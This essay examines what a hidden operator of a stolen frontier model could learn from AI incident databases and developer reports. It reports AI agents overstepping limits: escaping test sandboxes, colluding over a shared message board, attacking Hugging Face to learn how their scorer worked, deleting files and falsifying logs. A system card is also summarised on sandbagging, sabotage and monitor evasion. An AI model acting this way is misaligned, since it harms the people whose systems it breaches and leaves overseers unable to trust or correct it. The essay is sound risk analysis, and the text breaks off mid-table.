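# What a secret operator of a stolen AI model can learn from public incident records, and what its silence hides

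## Secret operators and the public record of AI failures

When an AI system harms someone or nearly does, the public may learn of it through an AI incident database, the press, or the company that built the system. Other operators can then change what they do, though how well this works depends on how willing people are to report incidents. A group secretly running a stolen frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, could read every published account but would risk exposure by publishing its own. Its silence would leave anyone assessing the model's risks unaware of what had gone wrong on the group's machines.

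### What it means to hold a model's weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. To produce an answer, software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into the next fragment of text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable computers can do this without contacting the developer.

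Most people use frontier models through a hosted service. The weights of Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic, stay on computers under the company's oversight, and users send text in and get text back. Because every request runs on the hosted system, the developer can inspect it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down. The developer loses all of these powers once other people have the weights. Zhang is writing about weights that a developer has released on purpose, but the argument depends only on where the computation happens, so it should also hold for a stolen copy.

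According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, the measures in or around a model that limit harm. If the same people had run a copy of the model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and could not have learned from how they used it.

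A stolen copy would keep the effects of training that makes a model refuse certain requests, because they are stored in the weights. A holder can undo them with further training. Output filters and monitoring run separately on the developer's side, so a thief who took only the weights would not have them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving and adapting the largest openly released models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and concludes that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The same reasoning suggests that a state body or a large organisation would be more likely than a lone enthusiast to run a stolen frontier model.

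### The secret operator

A secret operator is a group that runs a stolen copy of a frontier model and hides this from the developer, regulators and the public. It works under four restrictions.

1. Its part in the public record is limited to reading. It has the same access as any other member of the public, and no more.
2. It cannot report its own failures openly. A useful report identifies the model, the task and what went wrong, and such a report would reveal that someone outside the developer's control is running that model.
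3. It cannot ask the developer for help. A paying customer who sees strange behaviour can write to the company, whose staff know how they trained the model and may have had the same complaint from others.
4. It receives no updates. The stolen copy is the version that existed on the day of the theft. When the developer later corrects a fault, the correction goes into newer weights or into filters on the developer's own machines. The group can alter its copy, but it has to find the fault and design the repair by itself.

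The result is one-way learning, in which the group draws lessons from other people's failures and contributes none in return.

A real group might escape some of these restrictions. It might have a source inside the developer, steal a later version of the model, or belong to a government whose agencies share information privately. Each of these would weaken the conclusions somewhat. The pure case, in which every restriction holds, is still the sensible place to start because it isolates how much the public record alone can help a group that never contributes to it.

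### The public record and its terms

The public record has three parts. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which AI systems contributed to harm or nearly did so. The OECD monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents and hazards largely through news coverage. Developer disclosures are companies' published accounts of how their models behave and fail, such as the system cards released with new models and the reports that follow an accident.

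Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a disclosure of this last kind. The company had reported in July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them a route to the internet. In the August follow-up, it blamed both its own operational security and two tendencies of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This distinction matters to anyone else holding the same weights, because their copy would probably have the same tendencies even though it would not come with the misconfigured test environment.

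Incidents, near misses and hazards are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft prescriptions, and the model misreads a unit and writes ten times the correct dose. If a nurse gives the drug and the patient falls ill, the event is an incident, because an AI system contributed to harm. If a pharmacist notices the error and stops the order, it is a near miss, because harm would have followed if nobody had stepped in. If no such prescription has come up yet, but a routine check shows that the model in daily use misreads the unit, that is a hazard in the OECD's sense, an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm.

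The categories overlap. The pharmacist's catch also fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, and the AI Incident Database, which includes near harm, could list it as an incident. Because sources can label the same event differently, their counts are not directly comparable. Near misses are also the events outsiders are least likely to discover on their own, since there is no injured patient to ask questions.

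### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

No researcher has studied a secret deployment of this kind, and there is no confirmed example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This does not rule out thefts that victims never noticed or chose not to disclose.

News coverage in 2026 did not confirm the theft of a frontier developer's complete weights either, but it did report an intrusion in which somebody reached partial weights at a hosting company. Fireworks AI runs openly released models for other businesses, and on 6 October it found an intruder using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's notices. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it said the intruder had reached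 secrets (passwords and access keys), datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) gives the company's phrase as "incomplete models". A summary by Inc. Russia omits the word "incomplete", which makes the loss sound larger than Fireworks confirmed.

None of these accounts mentions a frontier developer's weights, and a model with part of its weights missing will not normally run as the original did. So the episode is weak evidence that anyone now has a working stolen frontier model. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access, then reported a partial loss about a month later, after outside investigators had helped. This is better evidence that when a company first says it has found no sign of theft, we learn only what its staff had found by that date.

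Other cases from the year involved access to a model rather than possession of it. Fireworks linked its intruders to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google have seen this trade run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and $1 million in total at some organisations before the access was cut off. The hijacked model keeps running on the provider's machines, so the provider can end the session, and the victim eventually learns of the theft from the bill. A secret operator of a stolen model would leave no such trail with the developer.

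The same distinction applies to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a small group of companies because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, in April the company was investigating a report that unauthorised users had accessed the model through an outside vendor's environment. It had not detected any compromise of its own systems at that point.

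In October, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The allegations are unproven. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that OpenAI found no indication that he improperly accessed or extracted weights. The authorities had not publicly established any foreign government's involvement, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The arrest prompted former staff to speak about older worries. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with the matter recall colleagues arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it invests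 heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. If the former staff are right, a theft would have been easier than one might hope, but their account does not show that a theft took place.

Politicians and companies also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, aimed at this practice. A distilled model may imitate the original closely, but it has its own weights and need not fail in the same ways. Its maker can also run it openly, so a company that distils is not a secret operator.

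Alper makes the same distinction in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but few cases are known of hostile actors taking the weights themselves. ("Few" is looser than the safety report's "none confirmed".) She is reporting on letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. Full answers, if published, would be better evidence than anything now available.

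So far, only the related cases are documented. Claims about secret operators themselves have to be inferred from those cases or based on calculations that illustrate how an effect would work but don't measure it.

### Lawful users who also report little

Failures also go unreported for reasons other than secrecy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they can no more observe the people who run these open-weight models on their own computers than they could observe a thief. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe what happens to it, and that a correction helps only users who choose to install it.

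Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff analysed the attack with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on the company's own infrastructure, so none of the attacker's data left its systems. GLM's developer would have had no way of seeing this work, and the public knows of it because Hugging Face chose to write about it.

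A secret operator cannot choose to report a failure, ask the developer a question or install the next version. A bank or hospital with an open-weight model can do all of these, even if embarrassment or lack of time has kept it silent so far. Outside researchers can also examine the same weights and publish the faults they find, which Tse and colleagues count among the main benefits of openness. Even a user who never reports anything gains from their work. With a stolen closed model, hardly anyone beyond the developer and the thief can examine the weights directly. Customers' reports would help the thief less than such research, because customers use the model through the developer's filters and perhaps in a later version.

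Lawful operators who don't report their use probably account for far more hidden use in total than any secret operator could. But everyone knows that the record for an open-weight model is partial, and a careful analyst can allow for that. The developer of a closed model may reasonably believe that its own logs cover all use of the model, but after an undetected theft it would be wrong.

What can a secret operator learn from a record of other people's failures? What does it lose by keeping its own failures out of that record? And who else, including the developer, regulators and the model's ordinary users, misjudges the model's risks because those failures are missing?

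## What the two main incident databases record and leave out

Both main incident databases start from published reports, mostly news articles. At the AI Incident Database, people choose the reports and write the entries, while at the OECD monitor, software does almost all of this. To see what a reader can get from each, we can follow one event into both. In the hospital case from the previous section, a model misread a unit and wrote ten times the correct dose. We will suppose that a newspaper has learned of it.

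### Into the AI Incident Database

A reader first has to submit the article. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the database had received when they looked. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, though some also run searches and alerts. What the editors see therefore depends largely on what a fairly small group of people reads.

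*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document and an incident as the database's own short account of an event. Ten articles about the same patient make ten reports and one incident. If the patient's family later sues, the database adds coverage of the lawsuit to the existing incident.

Before creating an incident, an editor works through five questions:

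1. Is there a specific event? A general risk or trend is not enough.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but a source must establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? It need not be the main cause, but the event fails this question if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Did somebody or something suffer harm, or come close to it, in a way that goes further than annoyance?
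5. Do the sources bear the story out? The editor needs one or more that back up its main facts.

If the patient fell ill from the overdose, the hospital's case counts as an incident. If the article only warned that models of this kind misread units, the editor would file it as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or come to light. The database excludes stories in which AI did not cause the harm, such as a company's AI programme leaking staff data through a failure of ordinary access controls.

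The editors record public allegations without ruling on them, so a story that passes the test may still be false. This is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The editor then writes a description of about 500 characters covering what happened, how AI was involved, who was harmed and any important immediate response. It leaves out technical claims that the sources do not establish. Tags record the alleged developer, the organisation or person who used the system, the people harmed and the system itself, as far as the sources identify them.

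Eighty words are too few to explain a technical failure, but each incident record also keeps the full text of its sources. Atherton and McGregor prefer to start from a primary document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure, when a usable one exists. An operator could therefore learn much more from an incident with a good technical investigation behind it than from one that rests on two short news stories.

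### Failures that stay in testing, and safeguards that work

Two of the editors' rules matter especially to anyone running a frontier model. Under the first, editors presume that a failure is not an incident if it stays inside testing or private drafting and has no consequences outside it. A model that fails a benchmark, or invents a citation that its user deletes, does not normally produce an incident. A demonstration that an attack would work does not normally count either, if it harms nobody. The database may record such cases as issues instead.

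Atherton and McGregor justify the rule as a way to keep the collection from filling up with every software defect, which is sensible for a record of harm. But the rule also excludes many of the cases from which an engineer would learn most. A failure found in a test usually comes with a known input and known settings, and the tester can try it again, while a failure in ordinary use often has none of these advantages.

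The presumption against including tests is not absolute, and editors have admitted some. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, three of the twelve matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests. The Claude models that gained unauthorised access during security tests reached real computer systems outside the tests, so an editor following the guide would have good reason to treat those events as incidents.

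Under the second rule, an event counts as a near harm if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have led to harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

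In the hospital, a dosing program that automatically rejects the prescription would probably count as a built-in safeguard. A pharmacist who catches the error is harder to classify. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows, so an editor might see a routine pharmacy check as part of the system. But in the same guide, a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer counts as an outside intervention. I expect most editors would admit the pharmacist's catch, but the wording allows either decision.

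Under this rule, the database normally leaves out dangerous answers that a developer's output filter blocked, because the safeguard worked as designed. It therefore records failures that got past the safeguards around a model, and hardly any that the safeguards stopped. A stolen copy would probably run without that filter, so the blocked answers would go through. The gap in the database follows from its rules, but nobody has published a count of the missing cases.

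### Into the OECD monitor

The hospital's story can reach the OECD monitor only if the press covers it and a news service, Event Registry, picks up the coverage. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The OECD retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models also label each article, and the cluster takes the most common label. For example, a cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

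Another model writes the title, the summary and the metadata, such as the kind of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles in different outlets, which the software picks by the outlets' ranking in their own countries. Finally, the software checks for duplicates. It turns each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar lists, and uses a language model to judge whether any of them belongs with the new one.

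The software behind the OECD's database adds articles to an entry for only four days, and it writes the summary when it creates the entry. The OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate events. Investigations of technical failures usually take longer than four days. Fireworks AI took about a month to report that an intruder had reached parts of model weights. An entry therefore mostly reflects what reporters knew in the first week, and any later explanation may be in another entry.

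The OECD appears to have changed its categories since it published that description. In November 2026, two further categories appeared in the machine-written explanations for the labels on entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. These were "Complementary Information", for updates and responses to past events, and "Beneficial Use". The first should keep follow-up stories out of the count.

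The model that labels database entries does not always do so consistently. An entry dated 10 November concerns Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website in June. The model labelled the entry an incident because the breach had happened. Another entry, about a police warning in Hyderabad, has a summary that describes significant financial fraud, but its rationale is that no harm has occurred.

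The hazards are also less useful to an engineer than the hospital example might suggest. Those from the same few days include a forecast of job losses in Germany, Norwegian limits on data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. These may matter for policy, but they don't show how a model fails.

### How large the databases are

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in the first half of 2026, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The monitor's total was about 16,133 when its newest entries dated from the end of June, about 18,547 by late October, and about 18,935 by 10 November. That is roughly 21 new entries a day since June.

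For comparison, Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a 2025 average of about 330 a month. The apparent doubling is hard to interpret. The OECD has been relabelling older events with its newer method, which could change the total without any new harm, and it notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its February 2026 paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks what the press writes about. It sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

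The monitor is also larger partly because of repetition. Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbots that encouraged self-harm and found 77 matching OECD entries for the United States in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained.

The AI Incident Database is growing too. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that its incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Editors added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, according to an *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026), and 148 in the following three months. Much of the work from February to April went into finding older cases that the database had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world, so a rising count can simply reflect more searching by editors.

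### Six filters between a failure and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. For the hospital they would work like this:

1. **Detection.** Somebody notices that the patient has been harmed, and does not put the symptoms down to the illness.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody traces the harm to the model, where they might have blamed a tired doctor.
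3. **Recording.** The hospital makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** A contributor or a news service picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definitions.

The chance that an event enters the database is then a product:

P(entry) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the chance that somebody detects the event, and each later p is the chance that the event passes the corresponding filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. Because each chance is conditional, the formula does not require the filters to be independent.

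Nobody has measured these probabilities, so any numbers are illustrative. If an event passes each of the six filters 70% of the time, P(entry) is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the database misses about 88 events in every 100 even though no single filter looks severe.

The filters also distort the mix of events. If two kinds of failure were equally common, but one passed each filter 90% of the time and the other 50%, about 53% of the first kind would enter the database and only 1.6% of the second, a ratio of 34 to one. Mengesha and colleagues likewise write that reporting biases "compound multiplicatively". They expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking people with resources, and to miss harms that are slow, diffuse or hard to attribute.

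Reading both databases helps less than one might hope, because they draw on overlapping sources and an event that nobody detects or discloses is missing from both. In the 70% example, if the first four filters are common to the two databases and only capture and scope vary independently, the chance of an event appearing in at least one is about 18%, compared with 12% for a single database.

Companies also share some failures with each other but not with the public. In April 2025, the American non-profit MITRE launched a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to Anti-Corruption Report. Neither database can include reports that stay confidential, and a secret operator could not easily join such a scheme.

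A secret operator brings p₄ close to zero for its own failures. Unless somebody outside the group reports a failure, the whole product is then close to zero too, even if the failure would easily pass the other five filters.

### What an operator of a frontier model would find

The 148 incidents from May to July 2026 give a fair idea of what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups. The largest are scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. Another 19 concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, and 18 involve robotaxis, robots and other physical machines. Only 11, or about 7%, are in the group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which is closest to the work a capable organisation might give a frontier model.

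Even within that group, many cases involve attackers. In at least six, people reportedly used AI against others or manipulated someone else's AI system, including a user who got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. At least three involve no attacker of this kind. An internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. An agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. A security firm's AI-assisted report allegedly led to the blocking of another company's web domains.

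The other groups are of some use to such an operator, because any language model could fabricate quotations and citations, and one of the 19 formal-record cases involves Claude. But many of these cases are the same failure in different courtrooms, so they would add only a line or two to a list of what can go wrong.

The proportions mean little. At least 13 of the 148 titles name Kosovo, more than the 11 in the agentic group. Atherton explains that he searched local coverage and worked backwards after seeing reports of manipulated media around an election there. He also notes that several agent cases from late July missed the cutoff and will appear in the next roundup, so the figure of 11 depends on when the editors processed the reports.

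### What one entry leaves out

An OECD entry of 9 November 2026 shows how much an operator can learn from a single case. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Claude a routine editing task, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes. He later recovered the files. The OECD's monitor classifies this as an education incident involving economic or property harm, with a low level of autonomy and a human in the loop. The entry's machine-written rationale describes the case as an example of the risk of broad file access and the importance of backups.

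An operator can learn from this that a current commercial model can delete files it was supposed to edit, that ordinary work can set this off, and that a person involved in the task may not stop it in time. The OpenClaw case somewhat strengthens this lesson, because a different agent reportedly tried to delete a user's data too.

The entry omits the version of Claude, the program through which it reached the files, the permissions it had, the wording of the request, and a log of the steps Claude took. It also doesn't record whether Claude asked for confirmation or whether anybody reproduced the failure. The news articles behind the entry may include some of these details, but neither the summary nor the rationale gives a root cause. Claude may have misunderstood the request, or the connected program may have mishandled a correct instruction. Another holder of the same weights would share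 the first problem but not necessarily the second.

The entry also doesn't show how often such losses happen, because a database of failures doesn't count the tasks that went well. Baude's loss might be one in a thousand similar tasks or one in ten million. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

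### What the databases are good for

The databases can be used to build a checklist of failure types. One credible case is enough to put a failure on the list, so it matters little that the databases are incomplete or list some cases several times. They also supply realistic examples for planning. An organisation can take the Baude case and ask what would happen if its own agent deleted a shared folder, who would notice, and whether the backups would work. A secret operator can do this as well as anyone else, since it only requires reading the records.

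An operator cannot calculate failure rates or diagnose failures from the two databases alone. They would need to know how much the system was used to calculate a rate, and would need logs, settings and a way to repeat the test to make a diagnosis. The AI Incident Database may contain such material where a source has published it, but its editors do not require it.

The absence of a case is weak evidence too. If an operator sees its model fail in an unfamiliar way and finds no similar case in either database, the failure might be specific to its own set-up. It might equally have happened to several other users whose cases were excluded by one of the six filters, or to the developer in a test that the editors would normally leave out.

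## What developers disclose about particular models

The OECD's entry on William Baude's deleted lecture notes leaves out the version of Claude, the permissions it had and the cause of the loss. A developer that investigates such a case can usually supply these details, because it has the logs, knows which version was running and can repeat the task. The holder of a stolen copy could therefore probably learn more from developers' own documents than from either database, if those documents cover the stolen model or a close relative. Developers publish system cards when they release a model, post-mortems when a release goes wrong, and investigations after a serious incident.

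### System cards

A system card reports the tests that a developer ran on a model around the time of its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September with the company's most capable model, and compares it mainly with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are some of the failures OpenAI tested for:

| Failure | Result for Astra | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document (prompt injection) | Resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% | Attacks by an automated attacker |
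| Letting a user override higher-priority instructions | Resisted 99.99% of the time | Attacks by an automated attacker |
| Serious misaligned behaviour, in which the model acts against its operator's intentions | About half as many flags as Sol | Simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| Destructive or unauthorised actions, such as losing data or making unapproved transactions | Significantly less likely than with Sol | Realistic browsing and professional computer environments |
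| Underperforming on purpose in a test | Could do so undetected | OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors |
| Carrying out sabotage unnoticed | Sometimes evaded the monitors | OpenAI asked the model to perform sabotage tasks |

The first row shows that the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly a factor of 18. At the lower rate, an agent that met 10,000 attacks like these would obey about 21. But the attacks came from a program built to find weaknesses, and an operator would still have to estimate how many comparable attacks its own agents were likely to meet.

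OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests, and its tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), without the filters its products use. A stolen copy would probably lack those filters too, so the results should describe the copy better than ChatGPT, at least until the thief retrains it.

Astra controls its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. An operator that supervises its model by reading this text might miss a larger share of failures if it switched from Sol to Astra and kept the same checks, even though Astra misbehaved less often in OpenAI's tests.

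Many of the numbers are poor guides to everyday failure rates. OpenAI built its hardest set of conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released, so someone with an early copy of Sol cannot assume that Sol's scores apply to that copy.

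OpenAI has also corrected the card. On 9 September it added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from release day, gives the headline results without either change. Neither document would help much in tracing a failure to the training data, because OpenAI describes that data only in general terms.

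### Post-mortems of a faulty update

OpenAI wrote two accounts of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users and agreed with them even when this fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

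The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out on 2 May and was more specific. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

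OpenAI did not publish the training data or the weight it gave to each reward, so nobody outside could reproduce the fault exactly. Even so, anyone who retrains a model on its users' ratings can still learn to test it for flattery and not to let good average scores overrule uneasy testers. A secret operator could make the same mistake if it tuned its copy on the approval of its own staff.

The case also shows how much developers rely on other people to notice faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

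### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The intruder at Hugging Face in July turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable to Sol in scale. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through a service that supplied their software packages, reached the internet through the same service, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that they ran code on 41 workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

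OpenAI gives several causes for the agents' discussions with one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Agents that had longer to reason were also more likely to join the discussions.

Earlier training had encouraged this sort of conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place that held the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that such out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run went on.

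OpenAI then repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This result is useful to a customer who builds on Sol with only a short generic instruction. It also suggests that the weights alone are much riskier than the product, though it doesn't show whether a thief could reproduce the protective set-up.

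METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

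The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find the solutions online. METR found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

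An operator who read only OpenAI's report might conclude that hiding the answers more carefully would prevent a repeat. If METR is right, doing so would not have prevented the original incident, because the agents already had the answers. METR's account seems more reliable on this point because it is based on the agents' messages to one another about the problem.

METR also found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases it saw were all small trials and easy to spot. An operator that keeps logs should still consider whether its agents can alter them.

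### What the two reports leave out

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. One of the seven questions that METR agreed with OpenAI to answer was about that prompt. OpenAI's report also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's post-mortem includes some.

OpenAI also set the limits of METR's work. METR's review covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but in practice it dealt almost entirely with the last week. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether there had been a wider pattern of similar incidents, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. It let METR publish thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private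 version. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR relied heavily on agents running Sol to read the transcripts, even though Sol was one of the models under investigation. It acknowledges that these agents made errors, that it took some time to catch them, and that others probably remain.

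These gaps make it hard to know how far the findings apply to other models. One of METR's main transcript sets had 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. Readers can't tell from these counts which model was more prone to join in without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond these two. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to the package service. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, though OpenAI stresses that its later training was different. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped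 from a test environment or made up results.

So it would be sensible for any operator of a capable agent to check that tasks are solvable before a long run, and to give the model an acceptable way to stop when they are not. The operator could also limit how long an agent works without review, and treat any service that several agents share as a possible channel between them. These precautions are inferences from one incident and nobody has tested them together, but they are more specific than anything in the databases.

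### How long the public waited

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. The public learned about it in stages:

| Date | What became public | Days since 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account | 18 |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' message boards at a security conference | 25 |
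| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their full reports | 46 |

The earlier warnings took longer to become public. An agent had left a message for other agents on 12 May, 85 days before the conference. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the company's security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service and shut it down. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

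OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Part of the delay after the break-in was due to ignorance. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not compare credentials until 20 July, when they found that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) made its first announcement the next day, and a stricter publication deadline could hardly have brought it forward. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the months of silence about the message boards, since at least one team had seen them in May.

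Fireworks AI likewise took about a month to report that an intruder had reached parts of model weights. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but in both, the most useful information came weeks after the first notice.

On 6 July, before the public knew, OpenAI privately told JFrog, the company that makes the package software, about one of the flaws the agents had used. JFrog was the only company able to repair the product, and OpenAI had shut the service down the day before.

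### Reports that go to authorities

The law can also require a developer to report an incident without requiring it to tell the public. Sidhu and colleagues set out the triggers under three laws, and the deadlines for California and the EU:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which has four forms described below | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
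| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | The state of New York |
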